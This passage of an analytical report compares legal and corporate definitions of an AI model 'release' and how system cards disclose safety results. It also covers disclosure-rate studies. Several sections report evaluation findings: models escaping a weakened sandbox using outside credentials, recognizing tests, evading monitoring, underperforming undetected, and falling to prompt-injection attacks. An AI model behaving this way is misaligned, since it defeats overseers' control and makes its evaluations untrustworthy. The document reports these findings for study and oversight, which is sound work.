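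SB 53 makes an exception for access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so a company can give an unreleased model to a safety laboratory without first publishing a report. The word "primary" matters when a customer both tests a model and gets work done with it. Before launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI gave it to companies such as Thomson Reuters, which tried it in its legal assistant, and Carlyle, which used it to extract financial data. OpenAI called them "alpha testers" but presented their results as examples of how the model "performs in production". The exception would apply if those companies were mainly comparing models, but it would be difficult to call evaluation the primary purpose if they were already serving clients with the new model. The law does not specify how to weigh testing against client work.

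### What "placing on the market" means in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This applies whether the company charges for the model or gives it away. The Act lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give nine examples of how a model can be released. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), another law firm's summary, lists them all. They include an API, a cloud computing service, a download, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, and a copy on a customer's own machines, so supplying a single customer can be enough. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base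 its enforcement on them.

A developer outside Europe can also place a model on the EU market indirectly. For example, an American developer might sell API access to an American software company that builds a product with the model and sells that product in France. Once the product is on the EU market, the Commission treats the model as being on the market too, and normally holds the developer responsible. The developer can avoid this responsibility by clearly and unequivocally ruling out use in the EU. If the software company then sells its product there anyway, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider.

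The Commission counts a large pre-training run, the first long stage of training on a huge amount of data, and anything the developer later does to the result, before or after launch, as one model. A developer can thus sell several versions under different names that the EU considers a single model. Outsiders usually can't tell, because they don't know which versions come from the same run.

New versions therefore don't restart the process, but the developer must keep its documents up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU's code of practice, has a separate part on updating model reports.

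The broad definition may also give companies more time to make older models comply. According to the European Commission, companies have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4.1 probably qualifies, since OpenAI opened it to all developers in April 2025. On a literal reading, a company could keep improving such a model and claim the later deadline for its newest version too.

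As a guide, the Commission treats a customer who modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25, which few customers could afford. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations, so a developer's secrecy about its training can lower the threshold for its customers.

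Customers who fine-tune an API-only model may never hold its weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. The developer could then remain responsible for a version that a customer trained through its API.

### Updates to a model already in use

API customers choose a model by name, but the company can change which model that name refers to. A system card from the original launch may therefore not describe the model that answers a request a year later. OpenAI made a similar change in ChatGPT when it gradually added GPT-4.1's improvements to GPT-4o and kept the older name. When it compared the two models, it had to identify the GPT-4o version by date, 20 November 2024.

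SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it doesn't define "substantially modified." Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so the law neither sets a test for them nor requires them to write one.

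Two companies can therefore make the same change to a model and have different duties. A customer who buys from both Anthropic and OpenAI may have to compare the rules in their compliance frameworks. The law sets no minimum standard for these rules. A company could base its rule on test scores, the amount of extra training, new kinds of input, or a mix of these. If it publishes a narrow rule and follows it, it can make fairly large changes without a new report.

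The companies' other policies give some idea of which changes they consider important. OpenAI's testing rules treat open weights and customer fine-tuning as major changes, and both can make a model more dangerous before anyone alters it. In an outline of its proposed federal law, Anthropic suggested that developers update system cards when they "substantially modify" a model, but it didn't define that phrase there either.

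Company practice is clearer when a model gets a new number. OpenAI covered GPT-5.2 in an update to an older card, and Anthropic published a new card for Fable 5.2. When a model changes but keeps its name, customers may not know that it has changed. A public list of versions and dates would help them more than another definition of release, because they could check which version the company had tested.

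### Seven cases compared

The table shows whether each case counts as a new release under each test. The entries for the two laws apply only to models trained with enough computing power to be covered.

| Case | "Public release" (White House) | "Frontier model release" (OpenAI) | General availability (Google) | "Deploy" (California) | "Placing on the market" (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only model below the frontier | Yes, but scope is unclear | No | Yes, after any preview | Yes | Yes |
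| Restricted-access release | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Yes, if offered in the EU |
| Updated version, same API name | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear; depends on the developer's framework | No, same model |
| Higher-effort "pro" setting | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | No, same model |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Only if it is the first public access | Only if it is the first release | Only if it ends the preview | Only if it is the first outside use | Only if it is the first offer in the EU |
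| Loan to an outside tester | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Internal use | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations and published a 244-page system card with it. The White House wording probably didn't require the card, and under Google's test both the word "preview" and the limited access would have postponed the full report. Under California's stricter law, Anthropic had deployed the model and owed a transparency report if the partners used it for their own work, however few partners there were. In the EU, whether the model counted as released depends on whether Anthropic offered it to anyone there or a partner built it into something sold there.

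Anthropic published a much longer card than the law required. The card also shows that a company can publish a great deal about a model it keeps from the public.

Some companies sell a **"pro" setting** that lets the same model do more computing before it answers. The weights don't change, but the answers can be better, and the model may be able to do dangerous tasks that it fails at on the normal setting. The threshold in California's SB 53 counts only the computing used in training, so the setting cannot turn a smaller model into a frontier one. For a model already above the threshold, the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified version" suggests that the setting doesn't create one, since nobody has altered the model. But SB 53 defines an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system", and someone could argue that the setting is part of the system.

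Under the Commission's reading, the setting is part of the existing model, and the developer of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing that model's risks. In either place, a system card is much more useful if the company says which setting it tested.

**Resale through a cloud provider.** Developers often sell a model through their own API and through cloud companies. California puts the duty to publish on the developer that trained the model, so the reseller doesn't have to publish a report. Similarly, the Commission still treats the developer as the provider when it uploads a model to another company's online library. The same would probably apply to a cloud sale, though the Commission wants to judge each case separately. If cloud customers get the model first, that sale counts as the release, and the developer can't wait until its own API launch to publish. If a second cloud company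 adds the model months later, that does not count as a new release.

California's exception clearly covers outside testers. The EU gives no matching example, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A safety laboratory that tests an unreleased model without using it in a business should fall outside the rules, but an early-access customer already selling a product based on the model probably would not.

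**Internal use.** A model that only the developer's own staff use does not count as deployed under California law, because no third party has it. Large developers must still send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that decides which customers' accounts to close would probably qualify. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chat product is a less clear case, because the developer could say that its engineers would manage without it, and the guidelines don't specify how essential the process has to be.

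## What do the published documents say about safety and alignment measures?

A company that publishes a document with a launch still has a lot of freedom over what to put in it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi proposes judging these documents by whether an outside reader can connect a measured behavior to a claim about safety, then to the protections, and finally to the risk that remains. Samadi argues that if a connection is missing, the document may still be candid and detailed, but it gives the reader only a summary of the company's judgment.

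Samadi examined eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including the GPT-4 system card. Newer documents from these companies and xAI have gaps in different places.

### Alignment training

In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI credits the model's better behavior to changes ranging from the pre-training data mix to the model's grading during reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good answers. It doesn't describe the old or new data mix, so a reader can't tell which change helped most.

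OpenAI gives better evidence on the results. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that Astra had learned to recognize one attacker's style. Six days after release, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and added a warning that a lack of failures in the tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

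Anthropic's figures for its November models have a similar gap between method and result. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, according to Help Net Security, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Customers who let the model run code would want to know what caused such a drop in a few months. Better training is the obvious explanation, but some of the improvement may come from the model recognizing the tests, since Mythos 5.2 suspects more often than earlier models that it is being tested.

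Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* first covers the catastrophic risks in the company's framework and the evidence behind the decision to launch. It then covers content safety and the model's general behavior, which Meta considers relevant to safety but outside those risks. A poor result on content safety or general behavior would presumably not count against a launch under the framework.

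xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) puts behavior first. It measures how the model acts on two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and then separately measures dangerous knowledge and skills. That is a sensible division, because a model can be able to do harm and still refuse, or be eager to help an attacker and know nothing useful. Grok 4.20 also runs in two modes, one of them with a single agent. Readers therefore need to know which mode produced a score before they apply it to their own product.

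### Tests for dangerous capabilities

All five companies test their models for the ability to hack and to help with biological or chemical weapons. They differ in how much they reveal about how they get from a test score to a verdict.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave expert teams two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in a review of the card. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

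No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so those numbers are less alarming than they sound. Anthropic also found that the model cited literature with little bearing on the problem and overestimated how original its small variations were. Some teams had trouble with the software around the model, which could have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to its ability. Anthropic disclosed all this, which is more than most readers could hope for, but the card doesn't give the score that would have changed the verdict, as Mowshowitz complained.

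Google DeepMind gives more attention to how it chooses what to test. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after the company's Frontier Safety Framework, explains how the company looked for ways that Gemini 3 Pro could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgment, then tried to estimate the harm in each scenario. The report calls these estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and the company uses them mainly to set priorities. Readers can dispute these priorities more easily than if the company had listed its tests without explaining why it picked them.

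Readers who want Google's full test results and plans for protections need the safety reports, because the model cards only summarize them, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says it is meant to give "essential information", including known limitations, protections and safety performance. A developer who reads only the card may not see the reasoning behind the summary.

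Meta comes closest to showing how a verdict on risk depends on protections. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before any protections were applied, though not for loss of control. With several layers of protection, Meta judged the remaining risk in every area to be "moderate or lower" and released the model on that basis. The case for release therefore depends on those layers, and anyone who gets the model without them has a model that Meta itself rated as high risk.

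### Outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (part of the British government), METR, and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Outside testing makes the company's account more credible, but readers cannot tell from a list of names what each group could do.

According to the card as Mowshowitz quotes it, METR received an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This detail matters for interpreting test results. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to check whether the model is too capable, because the released one should be less dangerous. But the early version is a weaker guide to how the released model behaves, since later training could have changed its behavior in either direction.

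OpenAI brought in Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection. This is useful evidence for developers because their products often read web pages and files written by others. In OpenAI's own tests of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, compared with 96.23% before. About one attempt in 480 still succeeded, so attacks would regularly succeed against an agent that reads thousands of hostile pages.

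### Remaining risk

Anthropic rates the risk that its November models will behave unsafely in high-stakes situations as "low". Meta uses "moderate or lower" and "acceptable". The two companies use different scales, so readers can't use these ratings to rank their models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the fullest account of how a company reaches its conclusions about misalignment. It divides the argument into eight main claims, several with their own supporting claims, and states how confident Anthropic is in many of them. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and has gone unnoticed. It is less sure of one supporting claim, that its training methods did not produce such misalignment. Based on the training methods alone, it calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

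In the report, Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely when customers use its models than when the company uses them internally, and only "somewhat likely" to be prevented if it did arise among customers. It then lists ways it could be wrong: the models may have more hidden abilities than it believes, abilities may increase suddenly as models grow, and models may recognize tests more often than anyone realizes. A critic can dispute one claim without disputing the whole conclusion.

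OpenAI openly acknowledges that Astra's improved ability to evade monitoring remains a risk. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the danger may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. A reviewer of the card on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, objected to this and to several other claims about Astra's alignment, arguing that some of the better behavior could be a warning sign. The objection has some force here, because failing to find hidden reasoning is less convincing when the model has just become better at controlling what it writes.

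### Why length is a poor measure

The cards vary widely in length. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another LessWrong review, whose writer admitted to skipping parts. Free Systems counts 28,000 words in the Astra card, which would take an average reader about two hours. Google's preview card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 17 pages long.

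A document may be long because the testing was thorough, because the text is repetitive, or because the company chose to put more of its material there than in other documents. Anthropic could keep the Fable 5.1 card shorter than the Fable 5 card partly because it had just published the August risk report, which has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. Google divides its results between a card and a separate report. Someone who compared only the cards would underestimate how much both companies have published.

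Removing material can also improve a document. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models nearly always pass them, and it later removed a chart it thought confused readers. Neither change made the card less informative. A short table listing each protection and the products it covers would help a business customer more than another fifty pages of scores.

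### What the Astra card tells an API customer

The Astra card answers part of the question, and the customer has to piece that part together from several chapters.

Some protections reach the API. OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behavior covers a customer's agent that browses the web or runs code, but OpenAI does not promise it for a product that only exchanges text. OpenAI also mentions filters "in production" that make jailbreaks much harder, but doesn't specify in that passage whether production means ChatGPT, the API or both. It also trained Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as high risk. It is clear who the user is in ChatGPT, but the passage doesn't explain whether OpenAI would flag the developer who holds the account for an API product or the developer's customer who is typing.

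Other protections apply only in OpenAI's own products, including break reminders for teenagers and the standard prompt against deception. In the card's tests for users under 18, Astra beat Sol in all six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders, but OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on. The model applies its stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. A company that builds a homework helper on the API can't assume it will get the same scores if its product doesn't give the model the pupils' ages.

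The customer therefore needs to add a way to pass on the user's age, and may also need to write instructions telling an agent when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's office tests, such instructions helped Sol far more than Astra, so a developer still using Sol has more to gain from writing them. A product that only exchanges text may also need its own monitoring for misuse. OpenAI doesn't present any of this as advice in these passages, so developers have to infer it from the test conditions.

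Most of OpenAI's basic safety scores are for the model without the protections around it. This suits API customers well, because the model stays the same whatever product they build. The comparisons with older models are less reliable for them. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so a customer whose software still calls an early version of Sol can't assume that the Sol column in the Astra card describes that version.

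Customers can see from OpenAI's dated change log which results have changed and why. Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives only the date of the latest update for most cards, including 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon, so customers can't tell from the list whether Google corrected a spelling mistake or changed a test result.

The other companies' documents raise the same difficulty. Meta's first Muse Spark report found the remaining risk acceptable for the model's use within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. That finding may not apply when a developer uses the model elsewhere with different protections. Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocked requests for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, but it measured this in its own products (its chat site, its coding tool and Cowork). A biology company that uses the model through the API could see a quite different figure.

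When a blocked request goes to an older model instead of Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers those about hacking and Opus 5 answers those about biology. The customer then has to read a second card to learn about the model that replied.

### Open-weight releases

A downloaded model stays the same until the user replaces it. The user can run the developer's published tests, add their own, and repeat both a year later. A hospital could test a downloaded model on its own anonymized records without sending them to anyone. An API customer can also run tests, but only on the model as the company serves it that day, including any filters.

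The same freedom lets users remove protections, and the developer can't monitor what they do or withdraw the file once people have copies. Meta's reasoning for Muse Spark 1.1 would therefore not support releasing it as an open-weight model, because the "moderate or lower" verdict depends on protections that users could remove.

Documents for an API model should focus on which protections surround it and which users get them. For a downloadable model, tests with its filters on are a poor measure of the risk, so the documents should focus on tests of the model without filters and tests after someone has deliberately tried to undo its safety training.

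### How complete are the documents?

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), the largest systematic comparison here, covers mostly downloadable models. It examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and rated 11 kinds of information in each card as detailed, only mentioned or absent.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned bias, often only in passing. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. The cards were also hard to compare because developers named their sections differently. Across all the documents, the team counted 947 section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model.

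In a second exercise, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models, both open and closed, out of 100 points. An automated system searched the web for evidence on each item, and three language models voted on whether it was detailed, mentioned or absent. The exercise cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Together, the models lost the most points on deception, 148 of a possible 200. They also lost 124 of a possible 200 points on hallucinations, which are made-up facts, and 116 on child safety.

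The method counts a document as missing if the search failed to find it, and it relies on language models, which can misjudge whether a passage is substantial. The paper refers to 23 scored items, but its table lists 36. The weights are a bigger problem for API customers. Safety tests make up 25 points and severe risks 20, but alignment training has no item of its own, and protections get only four points, so a developer could score 96 without describing its safeguards.

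The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 items of information, many of them about training data, computing power and how people use the models. Mamirov and colleagues, whose own scores use only public information, note that the index relies on information from the companies themselves. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

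xAI did about as well as Anthropic in one study and tied for last in the other. Both results can be right, because a company can publish a card with a heading for every major risk and still not disclose information about its data, computing power or users. Neither score measures whether the tests were good or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

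Most of the numbers in these documents come from tests that only the developer can run. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks for Astra from difficult conversations people had with its products. This makes the tests realistic, but OpenAI could hardly publish the conversations without harming users' privacy, so outsiders have to trust the company's selection of cases and its grading.

Mistakes can go uncorrected for weeks under these conditions. OpenAI took 19 days to correct Astra's scores on the health test. It deserves credit for the correction, but customers had been reading the wrong numbers since launch.

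Companies can reply that outsiders have other ways to check. API customers can write their own tests of refusals, errors and resistance to attack, and independent groups examine some models before release. Outsiders can also approximate some results from public material. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them. Another team could assemble a similar set, but it would need access to Mythos to run the test, because Fable blocks much of this work.

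Partners can supply evidence too. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic also cites a security firm that found one in six of the confirmed bugs were missed by every other leading model it tried. Readers can ask Mozilla about its claim, but they cannot follow up on the second claim because Anthropic does not name the firm.

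These replies work better for ability and everyday safety than for the gravest risks. Few outsiders have the experts, permission or secure facilities to repeat a test on biological weapons. The practical substitute is to let a named outside group inspect the original evidence and publish its own conclusion, even if it disagrees with the developer's.

### What companies withhold, and why

Publishing some details would immediately help attackers, such as a list of prompts that defeat a model's safety training or an exact description of what a filter misses. The bacteriophage teams' reports should not be published if one of them turned out to be feasible. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may train later models on the questions, by accident or on purpose.

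This is a good argument for withholding instructions that people could misuse, but a much weaker one for withholding test results. OpenAI disclosed that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, which warns readers of the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Anthropic likewise published the scores from its biology exercise. A company can usually report what it tested, how often the model failed and how confident it is in the results, and send the rest to a government body or an outside tester.

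Mamirov and colleagues make the commercial argument, pointing out that developers of closed models risk giving away their advantages when they document training methods, data and design in detail. A company that has spent heavily on better alignment training may not want to hand it to a rival. But the public gains if every company's models become harder to misuse, so it gains more from shared safety methods than from shared techniques that only make a model faster or cheaper. It would be reasonable to expect companies to be more open about safety methods than about those techniques. OpenAI's short account of Astra's alignment training doesn't meet that expectation, whatever its reason for keeping it short.

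Readers also need to know when a document leaves something out. If a redaction is marked and explained, they know where to direct their questions, but they can't distinguish a topic that a company silently omits from one it never tested. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on how its redaction rules have changed. A list of omitted tests in each system card, with a sentence explaining each omission, would reveal very little to an attacker or a competitor.

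## How often do companies publish, and how often on time?

How often companies publish depends heavily on which models are counted. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, found published safety results for 3.6% of the models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine flagship models from the United States, China and Europe. For five of them (56%), the developers had published tests for dangerous capabilities. Much of the gap arises because companies write most about their flagships and release many other models with little or no safety information.

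### Nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had results available at or before launch, which is 29% of those with results and 1.1% of all models reviewed.

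The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, about 95% of the total. The other 13 models are in neither group, presumably because their documents mentioned safety but didn't meet the firm's definition.

To meet the definition, a company had to publish a number or a substantive finding about a named model. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) lists the qualifying subjects, including harmful output, ways around the safeguards, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. General claims about safety training or testing did not qualify. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but this isn't a result for any particular release.

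This definition is sensible for outsiders because anyone can check whether a result is there. But it counts a model with one toxicity score the same as a model with a 200-page system card, so the share of models with thorough documents must be smaller than 3.6%. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis said no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

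Other counting rules lower the rate. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's results to the model's other sizes and versions, so a family of eight models with one excellent report scores one out of eight. It also counted 116 research models alongside 741 models meant for products. Leaving out the research models would change little, because even if all 31 results belonged to product models, the rate would rise only to 4.2% (31/741).

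The starting date may matter more, because the count includes more than two years before OpenAI began publishing system cards regularly in March 2023. A rate for 2026 alone would be a better guide to how these companies behave now.

SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank the companies on safety, because the companies name their model versions and sizes differently. It also pointed out that a company may have tested a model without publishing anything.

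The firm gave no matching figure for American developers. The long cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accompany major launches, but an American count under the same rules would also include small variants, old models, and API releases such as GPT-4.1, which never got a system card. The American rate would probably be much higher than 3.6% and well below 100%.

SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available. It could use that data to calculate separate rates for closed and downloadable models, which would be more useful to API customers than the combined rate.

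### The companies that made promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company reports its model's limitations. A company got a point only if its own published material showed it had done what it promised.

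The team used material available by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. For indicators about a particular model, the team looked only at the company's flagship.

Overall scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. These totals are a poor guide to release documents because they also cover things like rewards for finding security flaws and support for students. Some totals are also inflated. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make audio or image models.

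The score for public reporting is more relevant. It is based on seven indicators: the model's capabilities, its limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. The average was 64%. Anthropic scored 100%; Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia scored 86%; OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere scored 71%; and Apple scored 14%.

Much of that 64% comes from the easier indicators. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway for marketing, and all but Apple described inappropriate uses. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. That is 31% of the companies, less than half the average for public reporting as a whole.

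IBM and Nvidia therefore scored higher than OpenAI on public reporting, though neither got credit for any safety evaluations. OpenAI lost its points on limitations and appropriate uses. The team accepted only limitations specific to the model, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes did not count. The 31% is the better figure for anyone interested in safety documents.

A score of zero does not prove that no document exists, because companies remove old pages or bury them several layers deep on their websites, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious problem for an indicator such as protection against insider threats, where a company may have done the work without ever promising to publicize it. It matters less for public reporting, because a report that outsiders can't find does little to keep a promise to report publicly.

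The study can't show how often companies publish on time, because a company that launched its flagship in March 2024 and published the safety results in November would get the same point as one that published them on launch day. The study also covers only flagships, so it leaves out the smaller and cheaper models that many API customers use.

### The AI Safety Index

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies from A+ to F. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and did not check the companies' claims independently.

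Two of the six areas concern disclosure:

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Published dangerous-capability tests for its flagship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | Yes (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | Yes (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | Yes (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | D | D- | Yes (Grok 4.1) |
| Z.ai | D | F | No (GLM-5) |
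| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | No (Qwen 3.5 Max) |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | No (V4) |
| Mistral | D- | F | No (Mistral Large 3) |

The information-sharing grade doesn't measure whether companies publish system cards. Five of its ten indicators concern outside initiatives, such as signing the EU's code of practice or answering the institute's own survey. Two concern whether a company publishes its system prompts and the rules for how its models should behave, and Anthropic was the only company that published both. The other three cover incident reports, openness about extreme risks, and lobbying on safety laws. None concerns the date of a model's safety document, so a company that always published late could still get a good grade.

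The risk-assessment grade is more relevant because the experts based it partly on the tests described in model cards, but it reflects the quality of the testing as well as its disclosure. All three leaders got only a C+, and the experts complained that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

The last column of the table comes from the evidence that the institute gave its experts on biological, chemical and hacking risks. The documents marked "Yes" vary widely in quality. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each gave a verdict under their safety frameworks, while xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 without assigning the model a risk level. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests but described the changes in its documents.

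GLM-5 is a borderline case. Z.ai published its score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software. The institute didn't count this as a risk assessment because Z.ai had presented it as a measure of skill. Another researcher could reasonably count it as a dangerous-capability result, which would raise the total from five of the nine to six. A customer worried about misuse can learn something from the score however the company presents it, but without a judgment on what it means for safety, the customer has to work out the risk alone.

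### Three ways of counting compared

| | SemiAnalysis | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 857 releases by nine Chinese developers | Flagships of 16 White House signatories | Flagships of nine companies |
| Evidence up to | 15 September 2026 | 31 December 2024 | 3 June 2026 |
| What earned credit | A specific safety result for the named model | Company material showing that it reports safety evaluations | Published tests for dangerous capabilities |
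| Share with a document | 3.6% | 31% | 56% |
| Share on time | 1.1% | Not measured | Not measured |

The 31% and the 56% cover different groups of companies, so they don't show that disclosure improved between 2024 and 2026. The signatories scored in 2024 include companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which are not known mainly for building frontier models. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both groups, and all four got credit both times.

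### Late and missing documents

Most of what outsiders know about Western companies publishing safety documents late comes from journalists. In early 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that researches topics on the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, cite this as an earlier example of the problem they were investigating at Google. OpenAI offered Deep Research in ChatGPT, so the launch was not API-only.

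Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it the company's most capable model yet. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published a model card. The card appeared later in April, while Google was still calling the release a preview.

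Google's explanation makes the delay harder to excuse. If the company had finished its tests before launch, customers were waiting only for it to write up and approve the results. It already had performance results ready at launch, when it claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Nolan and Kahn called the missing report an apparent violation of Google's promises, including the White House commitments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to be covered by those commitments, but they set no deadline, so the missing report was stronger evidence of lateness than of a broken promise. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, complained more broadly that the laboratories' safety reports weren't keeping pace with their releases. He argued that companies unable to meet such basic commitments were releasing models too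 quickly.

Google also didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. It had let the British institute test earlier versions of Gemini.

That same spring, critics faulted Meta's safety report on Llama 4 for being short and giving little detail. Meta would still get full credit in a count that only records whether a company published a report.

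xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. The company had not signed the White House commitments, but like Google it had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. Nolan and Kahn describe those as including promises to disclose what models can and can't do and to be open about risk assessments. Neither set of commitments gave a deadline for documents on individual models, and customers of both companies could use the new model for weeks before they could read about its risks.

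The clearest gaps in 2026 are missing documents. The Future of Life Institute found no published dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, though the companies may have published other safety information.

Press reports are a poor basis for estimating how often companies are late. Journalists watch famous companies, and they are more likely to report a broken promise than a missing document from a company that never promised one. SemiAnalysis found 22 Chinese releases with a safety result that wasn't available by launch, and few of them are likely to have made the news.

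### How to count fairly

A disclosure rate is the number of releases with a document divided by the number of releases, and people can argue about both numbers. Suppose a company makes eight releases in a year:

- A flagship model, with a full card on launch day.
- A medium-sized version, with its own test results in an appendix to the flagship's card.
- A small version, which the flagship's card mentions without giving results.
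- An update to the flagship, with new results in a short addendum on launch day.
- A preview of the next model, with a card three weeks late.
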